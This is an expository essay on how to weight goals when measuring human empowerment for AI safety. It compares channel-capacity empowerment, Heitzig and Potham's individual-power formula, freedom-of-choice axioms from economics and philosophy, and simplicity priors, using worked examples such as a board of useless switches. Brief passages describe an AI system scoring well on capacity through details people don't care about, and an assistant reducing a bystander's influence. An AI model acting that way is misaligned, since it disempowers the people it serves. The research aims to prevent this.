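# Whose goals count when measuring human empowerment: uninformed and human-elicited goal priors

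## Why a measure of human empowerment needs weights on goals

AI safety researchers use "human empowerment" to mean the extent to which people can bring about outcomes they might want. Expressing this as a number lets us compare two situations, two designs for an AI system, or one society at two dates. The number depends on which outcomes are included and how much weight each one gets. Someone has to choose those weights, and a measure that appears to have none usually has them built in.

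Researchers want to measure human empowerment because AI systems may take over decisions that people now make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seizes power, because these institutions will have less incentive to respond to people once they stop depending on human work. The paper calls for research to detect and quantify this loss, but acknowledges that many of these institutions have no external reference point to measure against. Some of its proposed indicators, such as AI's share of economic output or the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, track who makes decisions but not whether people could still get a different outcome if they wanted one. There is little evidence on that question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first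 systematic large-scale analysis of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, had little empirical work to build on.

### Influence in bits

One popular formal measure of empowerment leaves out goals. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a quantity that any organism or robot could try to increase, so that engineers would not have to design a new objective for every task. They drew partly on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed that having more available moves tends to mean a better position. But counting moves is too crude in general, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. So they borrowed from communication theory, treating an agent's actions as a message sent into the world and its later sensor readings as the message received.

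Write $A$ for a sequence of actions and $S'$ for what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(A;S')$ is the average number of bits that $S'$ carries about $A$. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, and channel-capacity empowerment is its largest possible value over all ways of picking:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A;S'), \qquad \mathrm{MI}(A;S') = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(s'\mid b)}.$$

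Suppose a person can flip a switch up or down, and a lamp is then either on or off. If the lamp always follows the switch, capacity is 1 bit. If the lamp is dead, capacity is 0. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, capacity is about 0.53 bits, and at one time in two it is 0, because the lamp's state no longer depends on the switch. If the wires are crossed, so that "up" always turns the lamp off and "down" always turns it on, capacity is 1 bit again.

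The maximisation is only a way to score the situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that empowerment measures the agent's potential influence on the world, regardless of what the agent actually does. Later work on human power mostly replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world.

The formula contains no goals, and Klyubin and colleagues recognised the consequence. They imagine a creature that lives in total darkness. If evolution favoured high empowerment, it would remove the creature's eyes, because they register no effect of anything the creature does. But if the creature can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is any use. This became a practical concern when AI researchers applied the measure to people. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning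 to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, built AI assistants that increase an approximation of a human's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains the attraction of this approach, which is that such an assistant should help a person reach as many future states as possible without having to work out which of them the person wants.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how badly a measure without weights on goals can fail. In their example, a person stands in a hub with four surrounding rooms and a board of seven on-off switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms, but nobody knows which. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. An AI system decides which of these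 moves take effect, and it has two possible policies. One makes the switches work and keeps the rooms shut, and the other opens the rooms and freezes the switches.

With live switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable moves. Three steps give $8^3 = 512$ different histories, or $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. With open rooms, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 histories, or $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. The board therefore has over five bits more capacity, even though the person can reach no room with it and can reach whichever room they want with the open rooms. Even the 3.70 bits overstate what matters to this person, since only $\log_2 4 = 2$ of them concern the choice of room and the rest come from timing.

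Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the board has the higher capacity whenever the switches outnumber the goals, and that the margin grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. They think real environments resemble the example in this respect, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the detail of the world. For example, someone may want a room to be clean without caring where each grain of dust lies. An AI system whose objective is capacity can therefore get most of its score from details that people don't care about.

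### Goals and the chance of reaching them

The obvious repair is to put goals into the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a goal as a condition that a person might want the world to meet. Formally, a goal is the set of states in which its condition holds. For example, "I am in room 3" is the set of all states with the person in room 3, whatever positions the switches are in. Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues represent these as sets of histories. The measure sums over a set of candidate goals, called the goal set. It contains goals the person might have, usually including many they do not have today.

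For each goal $g$ in the list and each situation $s$, the attainment capability $C(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would reach $g$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham compute it step by step:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

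where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a person who tried for a goal would get there in two steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise never. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the capability is $0.95^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.72$.

Computing $C$ requires a model of how the person would act if they pursued each goal, including goals they have never held. The model can include mistakes and false beliefs, so $C$ can differ from capacity. Someone who does not know that the lamp switch has crossed wires will get darkness when they want light and light when they want darkness. Their capability is 0 for both goals, even though the switch has a capacity of one bit.

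Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure, combines the capabilities into one figure:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If the person can reach any of $k$ goals for certain and none of the others, the sum is $k$ and individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits. One such goal gives 0 bits, two give 1 and eight give 3. With the four rooms as the goal set, the open rooms score 2 bits. The live board scores minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. Heitzig and Potham rule that value out by requiring every state to belong to at least one goal, so that the person can always reach some goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement.

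The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how much the measure rewards reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. At $\zeta = 1$ the two cases tie, because the sums are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. At $\zeta = 2$ the second sum falls to $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$, so the certain outcomes give 1 bit and the coin tosses give 0. Heitzig and Potham derive $\zeta > 1$, along with the rest of the formula, from a list of axioms. In the 2026 paper they recommend $\zeta = 2$, partly because it makes the measure symmetric around zero. If $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, individual power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which at $\zeta = 2$ is $-\log_2 k$, while complete control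 over $k$ outcomes gives $+\log_2 k$.

Because people make mistakes, giving them more options can also reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing among $k$ options, with noise that leaves the intended option $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as any other. They show that individual power peaks near $k = (e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. If the intended option is 20 times as likely as each alternative and $\zeta$ is 2, power peaks at 19 options. An AI system that maximised capacity would keep adding options past that point.

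The two measures also disagree outside contrived boards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, with eight actions and five possible outcomes in every situation. They counted every outcome as a goal that somebody might have, so no influence was useless. They then ranked the situations by capacity and by a quantity that gives the same ranking as individual power, because it rises strictly with it. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order. The two measures agree more often than not on which of two situations is better, but a designer could not substitute one for the other.

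### The weights inside an unweighted sum

Individual power looks like a plain count, with nobody's opinion in it about which goals matter. To see what it assumes, attach a weight $p(g)$ to each goal and let the weights add up to one:

$$I_p(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} p(g)\,C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

These weights form a goal prior. The expression inside the logarithm is now an average, so the score is at most 0 bits, and it reaches 0 only when the person can achieve every goal that carries any weight. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, the average is the chance that a goal drawn at random from the prior would come about if the person pursued it.

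Now let all $N$ goals weigh the same, $p(g) = 1/N$. The factor comes out of the sum, and

$$I_p(s) = I(s) - \log_2 N.$$

The plain sum and the equally weighted average differ by a constant. As long as the goal set stays fixed, they rank every pair of situations the same way and give the same gain or loss in bits. Individual power is therefore a weighted measure with equal weights. Under equal weights, listing a goal twice doubles its weight, and omitting a goal gives it a weight of zero. The two versions can give different rankings or changes in bits only when the list changes. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach leaves $I$ unchanged but lowers $I_p$, because $N$ increases.

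The choice of goals can reverse the result in the switchboard example. Suppose the designer, unwilling to presume what people care about, adds all $2^7 = 128$ final settings of the seven switches to the goal set, which grows from 4 goals to 132. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not work out this case, but the answer follows from their set-up. With live switches, the person can produce 64 of the settings within three steps, which gives 6 bits. With open rooms, the person can enter any of the four rooms, and the all-off setting is always met because the switches never move. That makes five goals, which gives 2.32 bits. Individual power is now higher with the useless switchboard, much as capacity was.

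Unequal weights can reverse the result again. If the four rooms share a fraction $w$ of the total weight and the 128 settings share the rest, evenly within each group, the open rooms score higher once $w$ exceeds about one third. Equal weights give the rooms 4/132 of the total, or about 3 per cent.

| Score | Switches live, rooms shut | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
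| Individual power, four rooms as goals | minus infinity | 2 bits |
| Individual power, rooms and all switch settings as goals | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Weighted score $I_p$, rooms holding half the weight | −2 bits | −0.99 bits |

So adding goals to the measure does not by itself fix the defect of capacity. It worked at first because the list of goals included four rooms and no switch settings, a choice based on a judgement about what people want. If the designer declines to make that judgement, the problem with the board returns.

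The argument that raising a person's capacity will help them get what they want also needs an assumption about what they want. Myers and colleagues prove that maximising their version of empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward over long horizons, where the average is taken over rewards drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states of the world. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves a related bound on how well an agent adapts to new rewards, also under what it calls an "uninformed reward prior". Neither theorem makes capacity equal to a weighted sum over goals, but they show that the case for capacity as a help to people depends on a distribution over wants. In the switchboard world, a distribution of that kind assigns value to switch settings as readily as to rooms.

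### Scoring weights and beliefs

The literature uses "prior" for two kinds of distribution over goals. One sets how much each goal counts when someone scores a situation. The other represents an observer's belief about which goal a particular person currently holds. Their formulas may look identical even though the numbers can differ greatly.

Suppose a woman can travel to any of twenty towns, including her own, and an observer is 99 per cent sure that she wants to stay at home. Then every road out of town closes. With weights taken from the observer's belief, her score falls from 0 to $\log_2 0.99$, a loss of about 0.014 bits. With equal weights, the loss is $\log_2 20$, about 4.3 bits. A helper deciding what to do for her this afternoon has good reason to use the observer's belief. But the smaller figure would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether she still controls where she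 lives, because it stays small as long as she doesn't want to leave.

Heitzig and Potham's AI system models how people would act for each possible goal but deliberately forms no view about which goal anyone has because, they argue, human goals change and observed behaviour does not determine them. They contrast this design with assistance games, in which an AI system starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. But they also sketch a middle way, in which a prior over goals replaces the equally weighted sum and the system updates that prior as it learns about the person. Fast learning would turn the system into an ordinary assistant, while slow learning would keep it close to one that only empowers people. The same distribution would represent the system's belief about the person's goal and weight the goals in the score, so goals the person does not currently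 hold would drop out of the score as the system becomes more certain.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the distinction more sharply. One of their quantities measures how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, and it needs a prior belief about that goal. They write that this prior belongs to whoever tries to infer the goal. Individual power "carries no prior", since the system computes it from a known list of goals, without any belief about which one the person is pursuing.

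As a statement about beliefs this is right. It does not make the measure neutral between goals. Each goal on the list counts once, everything off the list counts for nothing, and the switchboard shows that this can decide which of two policies comes out ahead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues supply the translation themselves. Imagine an event "success" that has probability $C(s,g)^{\zeta}$ when the goal is $g$, and draw the goal uniformly from the list. Then

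$$I(s) = \log_2 N + \log_2 \Pr(\text{success} \mid s),$$

which is the equation of the previous section with a probability in place of the average. They also grant that a different list of goals would give different numbers.

The distinction also matters for data about human wants. A survey may find that 30 per cent of people want to live by the sea. A measure can give that goal a weight of 0.3 for everyone, including people who dislike the sea, if the weight is not meant as an estimate of what any one person wants. Myers and colleagues allow for this reading, noting that their distribution of rewards could represent uncertainty about one person, a set of skills a person might try, or a population of people with different aims. A goal prior used as a scoring rule can come from any of the three.

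The weights can be set in several ways. Equal weights give every goal on the list the same share. A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals with short descriptions, on the assumption that people are more likely to want a clean room than an exact arrangement of dust. Both are uninformed priors because they use no data about what people want. Elicited priors do use such data. Some take their weights from what people say in surveys, interviews or public deliberation, and others infer them from what people choose and how they act. A designer who trusts no single prior can compute the score under a range of them and check which comparisons hold throughout.

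## The case for weighting all possible goals equally

Equal weights have defenders in AI safety, economics and political philosophy. In AI safety, Heitzig and Potham start from how little a machine can know about what people want. They argue that goals change, that predictions about them will always be uncertain, and that behaviour does not fully reveal them. A woman who cycles to work every day may love cycling or may be saving for a car, and her trips look the same either way. Heitzig and Potham therefore propose measuring people's ability to bring about any condition they might desire.

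Heitzig and Potham's AI system still needs a model of how the world works and of how people would act on each goal. They call this knowledge structural and think a system can acquire it more reliably than an understanding of what matters to people. They see the same problem in proposals to have AI systems promote human values or a list of fundamental capabilities, because such a list is hard to compile. Their working hypothesis is that a system with no view about people's actual goals could be both safe and useful.

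One example shows how such a system could help without guessing. A person wants a robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order one time in ten. The robot commits in advance to how many times it must hear the same order before it acts, and each step of delay multiplies the person's capability by 0.99. If a single order is enough, capability for each of the two goals is 0.89. If the robot asks for one confirmation, capability rises to 0.964, because the person can catch most slips and start again. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay reduces capability more than the extra check raises it. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation, and would do so under any weights on A and B, since the rule treats them alike.

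Researchers had already built assistants that use channel capacity as the objective instead of inferring goals. Capacity is hard to compute, so they used substitutes, which Heitzig and Potham describe. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, used the variance of the states a person would end up in by acting at random. Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to represent states in a form that let them approximate capacity. Du and colleagues reported that their assistant helped people pilot a simulated lunar lander, and Myers and colleagues reported that theirs helped in simulated tasks, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. This is weak support for equal weights, because neither assistant added up goals, and a pilot trying to land mostly wants outcomes that better control would also bring. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* later found that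 an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence by increasing one person's empowerment.

### What each axiom fixes

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from a list of axioms about how to combine a person's capabilities for different goals. Under the first axiom, neutrality, power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If a man could emigrate with probability 0.9 and learn the cello with probability 0.2, swapping the two probabilities would have to leave his power unchanged.

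Power must also rise continuously with each capability, and it must satisfy independence. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its level must not affect which of them gives more power. A classical theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that power has the form

$$I(s) = F\Big(\sum_{g} f\big(C(s,g)\big)\Big),$$

where $F$ and $f$ are continuous and increasing. Neutrality makes $f$ the same for every goal. Without it, each goal could have a function of its own. Unreachable-goal invariance, under which adding a goal with capability 0 changes nothing, sets $f(0) = 0$ and lets the same $F$ and $f$ serve for lists of any length.

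Three further axioms determine the shape of the two functions. One of them, reliability preference, requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, for example when capabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.3 and 0.7. That happens only if $f$ is strictly convex, meaning it gets steeper as capability grows.

Delay invariance narrows the choice of convex function. It requires the ranking of two situations to stay the same when every goal takes longer to reach and all capabilities shrink by the same factor. The function $x + x^2$ violates this requirement. It ranks one goal at capability 1 above two goals at 0.6 (2 versus 1.92), but the order reverses when all capabilities halve (0.75 versus 0.78). A power function $x^{\zeta}$ satisfies the requirement, because shrinking all capabilities by the same factor multiplies every situation's sum by the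 same number. Convexity requires $\zeta > 1$.

Additivity then requires $F$ to be the logarithm. When two parts of life do not affect each other and each goal combines one condition from each part, power over the combinations must equal the sum of the powers over the two parts. For example, a person who can choose among 4 rooms and, separately, among 8 radio stations can reach 32 combinations, and $\log_2 32 = \log_2 4 + \log_2 8 = 2 + 3$. The logarithm completes the formula for individual power.

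Equal weights come from the neutrality axiom in this derivation, but a designer who wants unequal weights must also change the reliability preference axiom. Suppose one goal weighs 2 and another weighs 1, with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 and $\zeta = 2$. Moving 0.1 of capability from the first goal to the second lowers the weighted sum of squared capabilities from 0.76 to 0.69, although reliability preference requires power to rise. If the designer applies reliability preference only between goals of equal weight, the other steps lead to the weighted score $I_p$, up to a constant. Additivity still holds if a combined goal's weight is the product of its parts' weights. So someone can accept nearly all of Heitzig and Potham's derivation and still reject equal weights. Neutrality needs a separate argument, and theirs is that nobody can know people's goals well enough to weight them.

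That claim fits awkwardly with their suggestion to extract the list of goals from large language models, which encode generic human goals. They note that training such models mostly takes statistical data about what people in general want, which avoids collecting data on any one individual. But data about human wants will then have determined which goals are on the list, and staying neutral among those goals only rules out using more of that data afterwards.

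### Counting the options on a menu

Economists reached a similar result earlier, while asking how to compare the freedom that two menus offer. A menu here is the set of options open to a person, who gets whichever one they pick. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither leaves a choice.
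- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, does not change which offers more freedom.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the options. They called this rule naive.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof that the three axioms rank menus by size alone, with larger menus ranked higher. Menus of drinks can illustrate it. By the first axiom, tea alone ties with coffee alone, and by the third, adding milk to both preserves the tie, so {tea, milk} ties with {coffee, milk}. Milk alone also ties with water alone, so adding coffee to each makes {coffee, milk} tie with {coffee, water}. Therefore {tea, milk} ties with {coffee, water}, which shares no drink with it. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any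 two menus of the same size tie. For menus of different sizes, the second axiom says that {tea, coffee} beats {tea}. Adding milk to both means that {tea, coffee, milk} beats {tea, milk}, and therefore every other pair, since all pairs tie.

Foster then weakens the axioms to find out which matters most. If adding a second option need only leave freedom no lower than before, the axioms allow both counting and a ranking in which all menus tie. If adding the same new option to two menus may also turn a strict ranking into a tie, the axioms allow rules that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. All these rules treat every option alike, and Foster concludes that the axiom about single-option menus is the key one. It has the same role as neutrality in Heitzig and Potham's derivation. When every option is a goal that the person can reach for certain, individual power is the logarithm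 of Pattanaik and Xu's count. Foster also suggests that dropping the single-option axiom could lead to a rule that gives each option a positive weight and adds up the weights on the menu, which would amount to a goal prior.

Foster's view of counting options depends on what the measurer knows. If the measurer has no information that distinguishes the options, counting can't be faulted for ignoring their quality. But economists usually have some information about people's preferences, and Foster thinks supporters of counting must then explain why they leave it out. Heitzig and Potham would answer that the information is too poor to rely on. That defence weakens as evidence about what people want improves, so anyone who would still weight goals equally given good evidence needs another reason to set aside known preferences.

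### A judge with no favourites

In Pattanaik and Xu's framework, people get exactly what they choose, which rarely happens in practice. *Neutral Freedom and Freedom as Control* (Sher, 2021) extends the argument to imperfect control by treating options as lotteries over outcomes. Applying for a job, for example, is a lottery between getting it and not getting it.

Sher measures freedom through the eyes of a judge who values a menu before knowing what the person choosing from it will want. Write $\ell$ for a lottery, as a list of the probabilities of $n$ outcomes, and $u$ for a list of how much the person will turn out to value each outcome. The expected value of the lottery to that person is $u \cdot \ell$, the sum of each probability times the matching value. The judge assumes that the person will pick the best lottery on the menu $M$ once $u$ is known, and averages over a distribution $p$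 of possible values:

$$V(M) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}\Big[\max_{\ell \in M}\, u \cdot \ell\Big].$$

A judge is neutral if rearranging the outcomes never changes the value they give a menu. For example, swapping the probabilities of tea and coffee in every lottery on a menu must leave the menu's value unchanged. Sher proves that a judge is neutral exactly when the formula can represent the judge with a symmetric $p$, under which any pattern of values is as likely as the same pattern with the outcomes shuffled. The distribution $p$ works like a goal prior that also records how strongly a person might want each outcome.

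Symmetry leaves room for disagreement. One neutral judge may expect the person to care about a single outcome, and another may expect them to be happy with anything except one. Sher therefore looks for comparisons on which all neutral judges agree. They all find that $M'$ offers at least as much freedom as $M$ when, for every list of values $u$,

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \max_{\ell \in M}\, u^{\pi} \cdot \ell \;\le\; \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \max_{\ell \in M'}\, u^{\pi} \cdot \ell,$$

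where $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ ways of shuffling the outcomes and $u^{\pi}$ is the shuffled list.

When every option guarantees a single outcome, this agreement amounts to counting, because the average depends only on how many outcomes the menu contains. Values are assigned at random, so the best outcome on a larger menu is worth at least as much on average. Foster reports a related result for the economist Kenneth Arrow's measure, which averages the value of the best option over a person's possible preferences. Arrow's measure can also reduce to counting if all preference orderings are equally likely.

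When people have imperfect control over outcomes, neutral judges no longer measure freedom by counting options. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. One menu offers each of them for certain, while another offers three lotteries that give the first outcome a 60, 50 or 40 per cent chance. All neutral judges agree that the first menu gives at least as much freedom, although it has fewer options. They also agree that better information about which action leads to which outcome never reduces a person's freedom. When applied to elections, the approach leads to a known measure of voting power, as Sher shows there and in *Freedom and Voting Power* (2018).

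Sher also gives the scores of two menus that neutral judges rank differently, and the following pair has those scores. The first menu lets the person choose either of two outcomes, out of a possible three, and be certain of getting it. The second lets the person aim for any of the three, with a 7/9 chance of getting it and a 1/9 chance of getting each of the others. A judge who expects the person to want exactly one outcome scores the first menu 2/3 and the second 7/9. A judge who expects the person to be content with either of two outcomes scores the first menu 1 and the second 8/9.

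Which of the same two menus gives more individual power depends on $\zeta$. With the three outcomes as equally weighted goals, the sum for the second menu is 7/3 at $\zeta = 1$, which is higher than the first menu's 2. At $\zeta = 2$, the second menu's sum falls to 1.81 and the first menu ranks higher. Two people who both weight goals equally can therefore disagree about which situation gives someone more power if they choose different values of $\zeta$.

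They may also disagree about situations with no choice. Neutral judges see no difference between a person who will certainly get tea and one who will get tea or coffee depending on a coin toss. Individual power at $\zeta = 2$ is 0 bits in the first case and −1 in the second, because Heitzig and Potham's measure penalises uncertainty.

### Freedom as such

The political philosopher Ian Carter gives a reason to set aside even good evidence about preferences. He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value. The interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021) reviews the argument of his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999).

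Liberals often say that people should have more freedom, or equal freedom, and Carter asks what they could mean by it. He holds that freedom is valuable partly as freedom, whatever it is freedom to do, and that this part of its value depends on how much of it a person has. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka instead regard talk of overall freedom as redundant. If the freedom to worship mattered only because worship is valuable, and the freedom to travel only because travel is, we could value each freedom separately without asking how much freedom a person has overall. On Carter's view, a measure of overall freedom cannot use the value of the options, because it would then measure something other than the amount of freedom.

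Carter's argument persuades only those who already think freedom matters as such. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett collects reasons why a liberal state might want a measure that takes no side on what is worth doing. The state may be wrong about what is valuable. People cannot know that their own values are sound unless others are free to challenge them. Everyone can learn from experiments in living that look misguided at first. Acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life. It is also unfair to coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject.

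These reasons also apply to an AI system that protects human power. Somebody has to set unequal weights, whether a government, a company or the majority in a survey, and they can give a freedom so little weight that removing it barely lowers measured power. Suppose a person can reach every goal on the list, and practising a minority religion has a weight of 0.001. Banning the religion then lowers the person's measured power by $-\log_2 0.999$, or about 0.0014 bits. With equal weights on a hundred goals, the loss is 0.0145 bits, ten times as much, and no official can reduce it by declaring the religion unimportant. An official could still take the religion off the list, so the protection depends on who controls the list.

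Equal weights can also cover goals that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody surveyed in 1980 would have said they wanted to publish a website, so a prior based on that survey would have given the goal no weight. A list of goals built from possible states of the world could have included it, if the model of the world described computers and networks in enough detail. A list taken from a language model is less likely to include such goals, because it starts from goals that people have already expressed.

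Carter adds up the sets of actions that a person could perform together without anyone preventing them, rather than simply counting options. Garnett describes him as measuring freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make. By this measure, the freedom to rearrange a warehouse could count for more than the freedom to sign a contract. Carter thus supports weights that ignore what people want, but these need not be equal. He also criticises Pattanaik and Xu for conflating freedom, choice and freedom of choice.

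The economist Robert Sugden objects that no measure of action can be neutral, since choosing what to measure already requires a value judgement. Carter partly agrees. He wants a definition of freedom that contains no ethical terms, but accepts that there may be ethical reasons for choosing it over others. The choice to weight all goals equally also needs an ethical defence.

### Options that nobody wants

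The most common complaint about equal weights is that worthless goals count as much as valuable ones. Amartya Sen, the economist behind the capability approach to welfare, objected that under Pattanaik and Xu's measure, a person choosing among three dreadful options has as much freedom as one choosing among three splendid ones. He thought it odd to judge how free people are without considering what they think of their options.

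Charles Taylor raised the problem for whole countries in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), where he compared Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Londoners have to stop at lights all the time, while most seldom worship in public, so by a count of restricted acts, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor concluded from this that freedom depends on how much the restricted activities matter.

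Whether equal weights lead to Taylor's absurd result depends on the goal set. If the goals are places a driver might want to reach, a red light causes only a short delay, and capability hardly changes. If the goals include driving through each junction at each moment of the day, the lights block thousands of them, while the ban on religion may block only a handful. As with the switchboard, a designer has to judge what people care about to prefer the first set.

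Carter answers by distinguishing the amount of freedom from its value. Weighting options by importance measures how valuable people's freedoms are in terms of other things, such as religious fulfilment. Carter agrees that this is worth knowing and objects only to calling it the extent of freedom. On this view, Sen's two people can be equally free even though one has far better options. This position is coherent, and a philosopher can report the amount and the value separately. But an AI system that has to choose between removing traffic lights and lifting a ban on religion needs to know how to trade one off against the other, and Carter's distinction does not settle that.

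Sher discusses an even starker case, in which one menu contains only bliss and another only suffering, and a neutral judge would say they offer equal freedom. Sher points out that one could defend this, because neither menu leaves any choice. But neutrality also requires that swapping bliss for suffering never changes how much freedom a menu offers, so a choice between bliss and a quiet evening would offer as much freedom as a choice between suffering and a quiet evening. Sher acknowledges that someone might accept the first result and reject the second, because there are many more situations in which a person would choose bliss. He also concedes that neutrality involves value judgements and depends on normative presuppositions.

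Applying neutrality only among options of a similar kind would limit the damage. Sher notes that this would be consistent with his other work on freedom, which allows different freedoms to have different values. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) also gives freedom an instrumental value that depends on preferences, alongside an intrinsic value. In Taylor's case, one could give religion and traffic half the total weight each. If there are ten religious goals and ten thousand junction goals, each religious goal then weighs a thousand times as much as each junction goal. This avoids ranking one religion above another, but someone still has to decide that religion deserves its own category and how much weight that category gets.

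Heitzig and Potham partly address harmful goals. An AI system that takes people's future power into account would weigh the extra option of hurting oneself against the options an injury would take away. They expect, though they have not analysed it formally, that the system would hand over dangerous means only if it estimated that the person would most probably not come to harm, and that it would be more reluctant still where others could get hurt. This argument covers only goals whose pursuit would remove other options, so a pointless but harmless goal keeps its full weight.

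Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses inferior options to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He takes an example from Sen, in which adding a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox does not improve a buyer's opportunities. Gustafsson generalises that an option adds nothing to the value of a person's freedom of choice if any rational person would prefer an option already available.

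His insurance example shows where this leads. Suppose the options are to buy insurance, to go without, or to get the same insurance free:

1. Rational people can disagree about whether insurance is worth its price. A choice between buying it and going without therefore offers more valuable freedom than having to buy it.
2. Adding an option never makes freedom of choice less valuable, so all three options together are worth at least as much as those two.
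3. Any rational person would prefer free insurance to both alternatives. By Gustafsson's condition, free insurance alone is then worth as much as all three options.
4. So being made to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom of choice than being made to buy it.

But neither of those last two situations offers any choice, so neither can offer more valuable freedom of choice. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value.

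Counting avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy Gustafsson's condition. Under counting, someone who can get insurance for free gains freedom if they can also choose to pay for it. A supporter can reply that we could be wrong to judge that no rational person would want a given option, but it is hard to believe that a rational person would want to pay for insurance they could get for free.

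Unequal weights do not solve the problem. A goal prior sets its weights before the menu of available options is known, so if buying insurance carries weight when the alternative is to go without, it carries the same weight when free insurance is available. Without neutrality, Sher's formula can exclude inferior options, because it scores a menu by its best option. But it then ranks compulsory free insurance above compulsory purchase of insurance, and so measures welfare along with freedom.

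*The importance of liberty is not in its value* denies Carter's thesis. It argues that freedom matters because it lets people do valuable things, and that it adds no value beyond the value of those things. If that is right, each goal should be weighted by the value of reaching it, so worthless goals should get no weight.

Garnett takes a position in between. He thinks the reasons for neutrality are real but limited. People sometimes misjudge which freedoms matter, yet they often judge correctly, and nobody needs to pretend otherwise about suffering or traffic lights. He therefore favours a measure that combines a neutral part with a part that reflects the value of particular freedoms, and lets the strength of the reasons for neutrality determine the mix. As a goal prior, this could take the form

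$$p(g) = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} + \lambda\,q(g),$$

where $q$ is a distribution based on what people value and $\lambda$ is the share it receives. Every goal keeps some weight, so no authority can reduce a freedom to nothing by disapproving of it. In the switchboard example, the policy that opens the rooms scores higher once the four rooms hold about a third of the total weight. They do not need half, because live switches let the person reach only 64 of the 128 settings. If $q$ is divided equally among the four rooms, they hold a third once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.31.

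## Weighting goals by how simply they can be described

If all goals are weighted equally, a board of useless switches counts for more than four rooms because the switches have more settings. A designer could try to correct this by giving more weight to goals with short descriptions, which doesn't require asking anyone what they want.

### Description length as a weight

To measure length exactly, fix a machine $U$ that reads programs written in 0s and 1s and can run anything that any other computer can run. Such a machine is a universal Turing machine. A program specifies a goal if it gives the test that decides whether a state of the world meets the goal. The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal is the length in bits, $\ell(p)$, of the shortest program $p$ that specifies it:

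$$K_U(g) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = g\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

The simplicity prior halves a goal's weight for every extra bit:

$$p(g) = \frac{2^{-K_U(g)}}{\sum_{h} 2^{-K_U(h)}}.$$

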